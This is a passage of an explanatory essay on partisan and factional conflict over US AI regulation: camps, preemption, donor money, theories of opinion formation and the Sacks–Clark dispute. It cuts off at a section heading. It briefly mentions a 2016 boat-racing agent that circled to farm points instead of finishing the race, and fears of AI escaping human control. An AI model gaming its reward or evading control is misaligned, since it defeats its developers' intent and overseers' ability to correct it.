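# Political Tribalism in Washington's AI Safety Debate

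## The parties, the camps and the laws in dispute

Politicians, companies and advocacy groups in the United States disagree about whether government should regulate advanced artificial intelligence, how strictly, and whether the federal government or the states should do it. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters of regulation cite dangers ranging from chatbots that harm children to systems that escape human control. Opponents fear that rules would slow American companies, help China, or shield the largest firms from competition. Both sides include Democrats and Republicans. Nearly everyone involved suspects the other camps of being driven by money, ideology or loyalty to their own side.

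### How the United States makes AI rules

Congress has passed no general law on AI. Presidents have issued executive orders, agencies have applied older statutes to new products, and states have passed their own laws, so a company that releases a model faces a mix of federal and state rules.

A federal law would bind every company in the country, but it is the hardest kind of rule to enact. A bill needs a majority in the 435-member House of Representatives and, in practice, the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority of senators can block the final vote with a filibuster. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Sponsors of contested measures therefore often try to attach them to bills Congress can't easily reject, such as the annual defense bill, or to certain budget bills that can pass the Senate by a simple majority.

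An executive order is quicker than legislation because it needs only the president's signature before federal agencies carry it out. But it can only use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Agencies work from existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives customers about an AI product, the Commerce Department controls which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary testing guidance for companies.

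That has left much of the new lawmaking to the states. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by automated decision systems. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which makes developers of the largest models publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

One dispute is over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the current version as legislation to stop states from making their own AI rules. Congress could do this by setting a national standard that replaces the state laws. It could also block state laws without setting a national standard, roughly as the proposed 2025 moratorium would have done by barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. An executive order can't override a state law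 on its own, but it can direct federal lawyers to sue the state or attach conditions to federal money. Supporters of preemption say that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. Opponents reply that until Congress passes an AI law, state laws are the only AI laws in place.

Money enters the dispute largely through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Ordinary political action committees may give to candidates directly, but only in small, capped amounts. Super PACs, which date from two federal court decisions in 2010, must report their donors. Some nonprofits that give to them don't have to report theirs, so the original source of the money can remain undisclosed. Both opponents and supporters of AI regulation had networks of super PACs in the 2026 elections.

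### The camps

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, McQue (2026) warns that the debate is not a clash between two sides. Writers count the sides differently. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) distinguishes people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by present problems such as deepfakes, and people who think about revenue and national security. In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, Mehlman and Perault (2024) describe two groups, "AI regulation optimists," who trust government to write good rules in time, and "AI regulation skeptics," who don't.

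The simpler map groups the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with the Open Markets Institute, a progressive anti-monopoly group, because both had warned the British Parliament of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules for their own benefit. The overlap was real, and the parliamentary report cited the two together. But Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, and being grouped with anti-monopoly campaigners makes an investor in AI startups look good.

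*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the most detailed map of the camps, dividing them into six groups. The map is the classification of one progressive organization, the Higher Ground Institute, which Kate Gage directs. As one might expect, it divides the left more finely than the right. It is still the most useful map because it separates people who share a party, and the six names below follow it with small changes. The names describe tendencies, since few people formally belong to a camp and some fit two.

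The AI safety camp wants binding rules on frontier AI because its members think the technology could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the camp's main electoral network, Public First, a deliberate pairing because the camp wants both parties to take up the issue. Its allies in office still lean Democratic, and Gage judged in *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the same map, that the camp had no power in Donald Trump's White House. The camp also disagrees internally about whether frontier development should continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want it to stop, while Anthropic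 asks for rules and keeps building. Some in the camp regard the company as their best hope, and others consider it hypocritical.

Much of the camp's money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers and donors who compared charities by how much they achieved per dollar, and at first it focused mostly on global poverty. The argument for turning to AI was that an extinction-level event would kill everyone now alive and prevent every good life that might have followed, so even a modest cut in the chance of one could do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat of that kind for the coming century, and the career advice organization 80,000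 Hours was steering its readers toward work on the problem. The largest funder in EA's orbit is Coefficient Giving, until recently named Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The link between EA and AI was not there from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and changed course only in later years. Not everyone in the AI safety camp came to it through EA, either. Hinton reached the same worry through decades of building neural networks.

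The tech right, which opposes the safety camp, consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want fast development and few rules. Its members include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI "czar." They believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches dominant companies and gives China an advantage, and that one federal law should preempt state laws. The label "right" fits the whole group only loosely, because Andreessen and Horowitz fund the Leading the Future network of super PACs with OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The camp's political home is still the Republican Party. The American Conservative calls it the smallest of three Republican camps and says it holds the commanding positions in the Trump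 administration.

The same party includes the MAGA populists, Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and want limits on AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, says that wealthy technology interests are building "technofeudalism." Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants to ban AI chatbots for minors. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a more conventional Republican, has reached similar conclusions. Religious conservatives are prominent in this camp, as are people who remember how the loss of factory jobs hurt their towns and expect AI to do the same. The camp's proposals are firmest on children and data centers and vaguer on jobs, where the obvious remedies are awkward for a Republican to support, according to The American Conservative.

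The boundary between the two Republican camps can be unclear. The American Conservative presents Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative policy group and quotes one of its advisers comparing unconstrained AI to a runaway train, while Gage lists it among the allies of the tech right, as a pro-AI organization that spent money for Republican Senate candidates. Vice President JD Vance is also hard to place. According to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he has consistently opposed heavy regulation since a speech in Paris in February 2025 but also distrusts the big AI companies. When some of their executives called for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse."

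On the left, the progressive populists (Gage calls them AI populists) see AI mainly as a question of who holds wealth and power. Most of them object less to the technology than to the small number of people who own it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building AI data centers, which would slow the industry and give the movement bargaining power. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to make the AI industry's political money a liability for whoever accepts it. Gage's category is broad enough to include groups whose politics are some way from Sanders's. Rob Flaherty, who co-founded Tomorrow Together, came from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes the group simply as a Democratic organization looking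 for a winning message.

The camp is within the Democratic Party and divides it. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the data center moratorium "idiocy." Building trade unions want the construction work from data centers, while two teachers' and professors' unions help fund Guardrails Alliance. Some Democrats are also friendlier to the industry. Saunders' *AIPolitics 18* summarizes a paper by Dave Vorland, a former Biden defense official, for the Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group. Vorland argues that hostility to technology drove working-class voters and young men away from the party.

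The AI ethics camp gives priority to present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, and the treatment of workers and artists. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The AI Now Institute in New York works on similar issues. The ethics camp is sometimes allied with the AI safety camp, but the two fell out publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety organization, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of frontier systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from ethics researchers, who said the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over damage the industry was already doing. The ethics camp leans toward the Democrats and has considerable intellectual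 influence, but it had no super PAC in 2026.

The last group, Gage's "pragmatists," mainly negotiates bill text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both of California, have argued for giving existing agencies more resources instead of creating a new one. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, could not agree on app stores or online news but introduced an AI accountability bill together. Outside Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation has gained influence by talking to every Republican camp in that camp's own terms. Many other legislators in both parties have no settled view. The American Conservative puts the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a similar middle group, generally friendly to business and open to persuasion within limits, and says the typical member probably knows little about AI policy.

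Some disagreements don't follow party or camp lines. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, favor letting American firms sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two conservative think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose these sales because they regard China as the greater danger. The alliances on preemption are even stranger. Gage counts Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren among its opponents, along with Bannon and Hawley.

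### From a shared topic to divided government

Technology policy has realigned before. Mehlman and Perault describe three phases before AI. In the 1990s large majorities in both parties admired the internet companies. Later the left wanted rules on matters such as privacy, and the right mostly did not. Then populists in both parties turned against Big Tech. AI reached Congress during the last of these, and for some years it hardly divided the parties. The main dates since then are these:

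- **2017:** Representatives John Delaney, a Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Republican, founded a congressional caucus on AI, and members of both parties introduced a bill for a federal advisory committee on the subject.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of the new administration.
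- **May to July 2025:** House Republicans passed a budget bill that contained the ten-year state-law moratorium, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.
- **Late 2025:** Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill and failed.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signed an order that created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
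- **March 20, 2026:** The White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to replace many state AI laws with a national policy.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress.

The dispute over the word "safety" began before Trump returned to office. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported in June that a goal the whole industry once shared had become an ideological battleground. The immediate trigger, though, was a safety chief's departure from OpenAI, and the dispute divided Silicon Valley at least as much as it divided the parties.

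The White House framework of 2026 did not unite Republicans either. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wanted Congress to send the president a bill that year. Within a week, Axios found Republicans divided over children's online safety, copyright and data centers. A Los Angeles court had just found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant," while Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said it was no bombshell.

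In the 2026 midterms, Democrats took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, who had held a 53–47 majority, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The Associated Press's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) reported that the party would have at least 54 senators and well over the 218 seats needed for a House majority. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.

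How much AI affected the result is disputed. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts representative and a leading Democratic voice on AI, argues that voters backed guardrails and that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can call several things major, and NPR's account of the campaign is about the cost of living and corruption. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, but that the election will still matter a great deal for AI. That seems the safer reading, since voters who were angry about grocery prices also changed who writes the AI bills.

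Trahan plans one bill that would have independent experts test leading models against safety standards and another on companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Senator Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, has made electricity costs from data centers a priority for the year. Committee chairs will also be able to compel AI executives to testify.

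Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and has promised to become "Mr. Veto." Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes his stance, reasoning that only a light-touch bill could avoid a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than people expect, since a crisis could build support or Democrats could add AI rules to a must-pass bill.

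With 54 senators, Democrats need six Republican votes to get past a filibuster and thirteen to override a veto. Whether they can get them depends on why Republicans hold their views, and party membership explains little of that. Hawley and Sacks, for example, support the same president but want opposite things from him. Working in the AI industry doesn't explain people's positions any better. Amodei and Brockman help run companies that sell much the same product, but they fund opposing campaigns.

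## Three explanations and what each predicts

Amodei may support rules on frontier AI because he thinks the technology is dangerous. Anthropic may also stand to gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Or Amodei may share the view of most of his friends and colleagues, and hold it more firmly because the opposing camp rejects it. The same three explanations could apply to Brockman, who may believe that AI will bring abundance, want the government to leave OpenAI alone, or share the outlook of the investors around him.

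The values explanation covers beliefs about facts as well as values. People differ about how likely a catastrophe is, how much liberty they would give up to prevent one, whether China would overtake a regulated American industry, and whether government can write a competent rule. Under the incentives explanation, people follow money, office or career, and under the group identity explanation, they follow their own side and oppose the other. Most people probably act on some of each, so it helps to ask what would change their position. If they would keep it under a new employer, donor and party leader but change it when they learned new facts, it rests mainly on values and beliefs.

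### Do voters follow their leaders?

The best-known account of how leaders shape opinion is in Zaller's 1992 political science book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. It gives a large role to party cues, which are signals of where one's party or its leader stands. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University course handout, sets out the theory's axioms. People who pay more attention to an issue receive more messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. They answer poll questions based on whatever comes to mind most easily, which is often what they heard last.

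A Republican who doesn't know where his party stands on preemption could therefore accept Elizabeth Warren's argument against it, then reject the argument once he learned it was hers. If Zaller is right, opinion on AI should be only loosely tied to party at first, then split along party lines as people learn their leaders' positions. The split should be widest among people who follow politics closely.

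Two decades later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the core of the model but withdrew much of what he had built on it. He argued that leaders often choose a position by guessing what voters will want, so public opinion partly shapes the cues that, in the model, shape public opinion. For example, John F. Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls did not show such a deep public commitment to the country. Zaller also accepted evidence that partisans adopt their leaders' positions without giving them much weight when they vote: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He also now thought that interest groups and activists, more than experts, decide which new policies a party takes up.

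*On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) uses the history of racial desegregation to explain how an issue comes to divide the parties. In this account, politicians first take opposing positions. Voters then notice the difference and come to like or dislike the parties because of it. Finally, the supporters of each party line up on the issue.

Carmines and Stimson scored congressional votes on desegregation from 1945 to 1980. Republicans began the period as the more liberal party on desegregation and ended it as the more conservative one. In the Senate, the change started in 1959, after an election in which liberal Democrats replaced a number of liberal northern Republicans. When a 1960 survey asked voters which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, about 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans,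 and 56% saw no difference. The parties' supporters began to separate on the issue in 1963, four years after the Senate. Once Carmines and Stimson accounted for how warmly racial liberals and conservatives felt about each party, knowing where the parties stood explained nothing further.

They concluded that leaders act first but cannot divide the public at will. Leaders "neither control nor manipulate," because voters ignore most cues and nobody can predict which few will catch on. The four-year lag comes from one unusually important issue, so it may not apply to AI. If it did, counting from January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, it would run to 2029.

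Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders think this explanation underestimates voters. According to Wikisum's *Abramowitz and Saunders*, a student summary of their 1998 article, the parties moved apart in the Reagan years, which made it easier for people to find the one that matched their existing beliefs. Many conservatives left the Democrats as a result. To find out whether ideology or party came first, the two political scientists used a survey of the same people in 1992 and 1994. Ideology in 1992 predicted party in 1994 far better than party in 1992 predicted ideology in 1994.

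*Exploring the Bases of Partisanship in the American Electorate* (Abramowitz and Saunders, 2005) tested the rival theory that people choose the party they see as being for people like them. It found that party was more closely related to ideology than to religion, class, union membership or most other social categories. African Americans' strong attachment to the Democrats was the exception. This counts against a simple version of the group identity theory but not every version, because belonging to a union is different from feeling loyal to it, and for some voters the party itself may be the group.

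The "top-down" and "bottom-up" accounts have more in common than their labels suggest. Zingher (2018) cites considerable evidence that polarization among leaders set off the sorting of voters into matching parties, so leaders separate first on either account. The accounts differ on what voters do when they disagree with their party. Carmines and Stimson allow for people who change parties, but the party-cue theory predicts that most will change their opinion. Abramowitz and Saunders expect more voters to keep their opinion and change parties.

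Saunders has since applied the argument to AI. If leaders drive the process, party elites will determine what the AI issue becomes. If voters sort themselves by commitments they already have, the elites' choices will matter much less. He expects the second outcome, but he conceded in May 2026 that AI ranked well below inflation and health care among voters' priorities. That weakens his case, because few people leave a party over something they rarely think about. For now, voters who disagree with their party on AI are more likely to change their minds than to switch parties.

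### Belonging to a side

Zaller's voters could be following a leader simply because they trust him to know more. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) describes a less innocent process. Liberals and conservatives can be expected to disagree about how much equality is worth, but their disagreements about facts, such as whether engineers can safely bury nuclear waste deep underground, need explaining.

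Kahan's explanation is identity-protective reasoning, an unconscious tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is safe to hold among one's own people. This tendency can benefit an ordinary person. Being wrong about climate change won't alter the climate, because one person's vote and purchases are too small to matter. But someone who contradicts friends on a subject the friends treat as a test of loyalty may be judged stupid or untrustworthy. The same reasoning applies to nearly everyone who has an opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

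More careful thinking doesn't seem to help. In July 2012 Kahan gave 1,750 American adults three puzzles on which the quick answer is wrong. One asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 13% gave the right answer, five cents. The people who did best on the puzzles were the most likely to reason in favor of their own political side in the accompanying experiment. Kahan thinks this is because skilled reasoners are better at finding faults in unwelcome evidence. If that carries over to AI policy, the many very clever people in the field are no better protected from this bias than anyone else.

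The theory assumes that a person's mistakes have no consequences, so it fits less well for Amodei or the chair of a Senate committee, whose mistakes could do real damage. It is also easy to misjudge which group a person is protecting. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves as liberals or conservatives. He argues that the groups that matter are the ones people deal with every day, and that political outlook is only a rough proxy for them. In AI politics, the relevant group might be a church, a research lab or a circle of investors.

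### What an industry can buy

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. In his account, politicians supply regulation in exchange for votes and resources, which an industry can provide through donations, fundraising and campaigns to persuade the public. The cost falls on millions of people, each of whom loses too little to study the question, let alone organize against it. Stigler thought firms would often prefer a rule to a subsidy, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy, while a rule can keep them out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board did not allow a single new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article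 never used the phrase "regulatory capture," although it became the standard source for the idea.

People who accuse the large AI companies of seeking capture usually mean that the companies want rules only they can afford. Stigler supports only part of this. He expected industries to use regulation against new rivals, but he also expected politics to give small firms more influence than they have in the market. He cited the oil import quotas of 1959, under which the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest received 3.8%.

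Compliance costs, however, can favor large firms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman cites drug testing and the bank safety rules of 2010 as cases in which large firms could bear the expense far more easily than small ones. So whether an AI law protects the big developers depends on how legislators write it. The accusation that it protects them doesn't fit well with a law like California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest models, though such a law could still discourage a startup that hopes to become one of them.

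Many scholars think Stigler overstated his case. In a skeptical essay in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection of replies to Stigler's article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein denies that industry generally acquires regulation. He thinks it almost always matters greatly whether regulators believe a rule will do good, and that scholars should find out where those beliefs come from. His argument turns part of the question about incentives back into one about what officials believe and whom they listen to.

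*Bootleggers and Baptists*, published by Bruce Yandle in 1983, explains how moral conviction and commercial interest can lead different groups to support the same regulation. Yandle had joined a federal economic council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators about costs, and was surprised to find that some regulated companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules. His example is the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The two groups can support the same law without deceiving each other or even speaking.

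In AI policy, a group that fears human extinction would be the Baptists, and a company that expects a licensing rule to hurt its rivals would be the bootlegger. The same pairing can form against regulation. An investor who would lose money under state AI laws may side with a libertarian who opposes them on principle. Drawing on her years in government, Dudley (2018) adds in *Bootleggers & Baptists* that the pattern is universal but that the moral arguments that win vary a good deal between administrations. Under Trump, an advocate who talks about children will probably get further than one who talks about extinction.

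Yandle did not think money explained everything. He listed new information among the forces that change the demand for rules, and insisted that "people and their ideas do make a difference." In a later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called the theory "perhaps novel but crude." It is crude partly because, if both groups back the same bill, their support alone can't show which of them got it passed.

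### Four events that could tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies something about how people will behave when their circumstances change.

| Event | Values and beliefs | Incentives | Group identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party leader changes position | Few people move, unless the leader brings new facts or arguments | Politicians who need the leader's help move; those who don't need it stay put | Loyal supporters move quickly, and the other party may move the opposite way |
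| A donor's interest changes | Nobody moves | Recipients move with the donor, even against their party | Nobody moves, unless the donor has become a symbol of one side |
| New evidence of danger appears | People in every camp become more cautious, if they trust the source | People move if the evidence changes what voters, customers or employers reward | People judge the evidence by who presents it, and the camps may move apart |
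| A person changes job or party | The opinion stays the same, or it changed before the move and helped cause it | The opinion changes after the move and suits the new employer or party | The opinion shifts gradually toward that of the new colleagues, often along with opinions on unrelated subjects |

The donor row is the cleanest test in principle, because only one explanation predicts much movement, but donors seldom change their interests without something else changing too. Job changes are more common but harder to interpret, because people look for employers they already agree with.

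The evidence row is less decisive than it looks. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) reviews research on why Democrats and Republicans respond differently to climate science. It concludes that the findings fit people who protect a prior belief equally as well as people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible. Someone who distrusts AI companies and someone who trusts them could both read the same company safety report in good faith and end up disagreeing more. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) finds a similar weakness in experiments that attach party labels to a message, because the label can change more than the reader's political motive.

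### Why one observation often fits all three

Zaller's 2012 article reports results from a 2008 survey. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters, 73% of those who did not favor higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who favored them. No obvious logic connects the two subjects, and Zaller suspects that people learned the combination from their parties. But he admits the survey can't rule out that well-informed people reasoned their way to it themselves from similar starting points.

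Votes in Congress have the same problem. A Republican who votes with other Republicans may simply agree with them. According to Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a set of notes on the political scientist Keith Krehbiel's work, even committee seats follow members' ideology more than their party. Critics reply that scholars measure ideology from the same votes that party leaders press members on, so the measure doesn't fully separate ideology from party pressure.

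Behavior that looks tribal can also be calculated. *Worst. Congress. Ever. Why?*, the introduction to a University of Chicago Press book, argues that legislators with quite different views unite behind strong leaders because they expect activists and voters to reward a win, and that they also gain by manufacturing conflict where the parties agree. The political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler argue that a party has reason to block a popular proposal merely because the other party made it and would get the credit. A senator who blocked an AI bill for this reason would look as if she hated the other side, though she might only be trying to win seats for her party.

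Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much one observation should change a belief about motives. For each explanation, multiply the probability it had beforehand by the chance of the observation if that explanation were true. Then divide by the sum of all the products:

P(explanation | observation) = P(observation | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(observation)

Suppose a senator has long defended state AI laws. Her party's leader endorses preemption, and within a week she does too. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the three explanations is the main reason for her position. The starting numbers are invented.

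| Main reason for her position | Probability beforehand (invented) | Chance of such a reversal (invented) | Product | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values and beliefs | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 13% |
| Incentives | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 39% |
| Group identity | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 48% |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The reversal lowers the probability of the values explanation from 40% to 13%. It barely helps distinguish between the other two, because a senator who wants the leader's help with a committee seat and a senator who is loyal to the party would both have changed position that week.

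More detail about her circumstances helps more than another reversal would. If she had already announced her retirement and wanted no other job, the leader would have little to offer her. Lowering the chance of a reversal under incentives from 40% to 10% gives 18% for values, 14% for incentives and 68% for group identity. If instead a court had struck down two of the state laws in the same week, she would have a reason on the merits to prefer a federal rule. Raising the chance under values from 10% to 40%, with the other figures as in the original table, gives 37%, 28% and 35%. These are close to the starting figures, so the observer learns very little from the reversal.

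The starting probabilities matter too. An opponent who was already 80% sure that she followed her tribe, with 10% on each of the other explanations, would end up at 89% and probably feel vindicated, although most of that confidence was there before she spoke. How the observer found her also matters. Someone who searches the news for reversals will find them, and also needs to count the colleagues who heard the same speech and kept their positions.

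### Shortcuts and motives

Following a party can be reasonable. Stigler pointed out that a voter has to spend time and effort learning about an issue but has almost no chance of changing the outcome, so most voters sensibly learn little. Somebody with a job and two children is not going to read a bill on frontier AI. If she knows that a party has mostly shared her values, and that its leaders have staff who read the bill, the party's position is useful evidence about what she would think if she had the time. Legislators face a milder version of the same problem, since they vote on far more subjects than they can master.

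The shortcut is only as reliable as the leader. It fails if the leader took the position to please a donor, and it becomes circular if the leader is guessing what voters want while voters wait to hear from the leader. It also requires a clear signal, which Republicans have not had on AI because Sacks and Hawley have taken opposing positions. Jessee, in *Party Identification*, asked whether party works as an efficient shortcut or a systematic bias. He found that in the 2004 presidential election, most people had policy views that affected their vote, but party also had a strong influence. So a voter can use the shortcut and still have her own policy views.

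A bad motive also doesn't make a claim false, which matters because nearly everyone in the AI debate has something to gain from their position. Suppose Anthropic supported a testing requirement only because the cost would hurt its competitors. The tests might still catch dangerous models. Peltzman likewise allows that a drug regulation can protect patients and favor large companies at once. An investor who opposes the testing requirement because it would reduce his returns may also be right that it would slow useful work without improving safety.

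Motives matter when outsiders can't check a claim. If a company reports that its unreleased model is dangerous or safe, its own staff may be the only people who have seen the evidence, so it is reasonable to ask what the company gains from being believed. A report that hurts the company deserves more trust than one that helps it. Motives matter much less once independent researchers can run the tests themselves. A pure motive doesn't prove a claim either. The Baptists made no money from the Sunday closing laws, but someone would still have had to measure how much people drank to find out whether the laws reduced drinking.

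## How the camps describe the issue and one another

Public statements are the easiest evidence about motives to collect. They show how a camp justifies its position and what it expects an audience to accept, but they can't show why a speaker holds that position, because a sincere person and a calculating one could publish the same words.

### The Sacks–Clark exchange

The best-known quarrel over motives began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave in Berkeley and published on October 13, 2025. Clark recalls being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be a pile of clothes on a chair. He says AI is a real creature, seen with the light on.

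Clark uses the fairy tale to make a fairly ordinary argument. Engineers set up the training for a large model rather than designing it part by part, and they can't fully explain or predict the result. His example is a boat-racing game from 2016, in which an AI agent learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because hitting the same target repeatedly earned a high score without finishing the race. He thinks today's chatbots have the same problem, since developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. He also points out that AI systems already write some of the code used to train later systems.

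His proposals are mild. He wants the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned models, and he wants more listening to labor groups and religious leaders. But a suspicious reader could worry about his remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things."

According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, responded on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. He combined the familiar worry about compliance costs with an accusation that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get the rules passed. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump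 administration* (Nolan, 2025), Sacks adds that China is the only other country with the talent and resources to win the AI race.

Sacks was probably wrong about who was responsible for the frenzy in the states, though whether Anthropic had a strategy is harder to settle. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, counted 219 AI bills signed into law in the states, 136 of them (62%) in states Trump won in 2024. He won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62%, so the frenzy doesn't seem to have been much worse in either party's territory. The group also cites an estimate by Dean Ball, who worked on AI in Trump's White House, that only a few dozen of more than 1,000 bills amounted to substantive regulation. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) could remember Anthropic endorsing only one state bill, SB 53.

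Clark's reply on X was conciliatory. He said that simple rules could help the whole industry, especially if they exempted startups, and compared disclosure about AI models to the labels on food and medicine. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This is a good answer to the charge that the bill would crush startups, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that a company gains when the law makes its rivals do what it already does.

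The two Anthropic texts appeared eight days apart and support much the same policy, but in very different language. Amodei's statement cites a $200 million defense contract, praises Trump's AI Action Plan, warns about selling chips to China and twice refers approvingly to JD Vance. It does not mention creatures or extinction. Anthropic comes across as a company of worried philosophers in Clark's text and as a patriotic contractor in Amodei's. Both accounts may be sincere, with each man choosing which true things to say to his audience.

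Several readers tried to judge Clark's sincerity from the essay itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that nobody would publish something that sounded so strange to ordinary people unless they believed it. The journalist Reed Albergotti agreed, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it," and described a real philosophical divide over what the technology is. The strangeness is some evidence of sincerity, because a company inventing a lobbying line would probably choose a less embarrassing one. But Anthropic can be sincere and still have a stake in the debate. Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical because it builds what it fears and benefits from talking about the danger.

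### The tech right on the safety lobby

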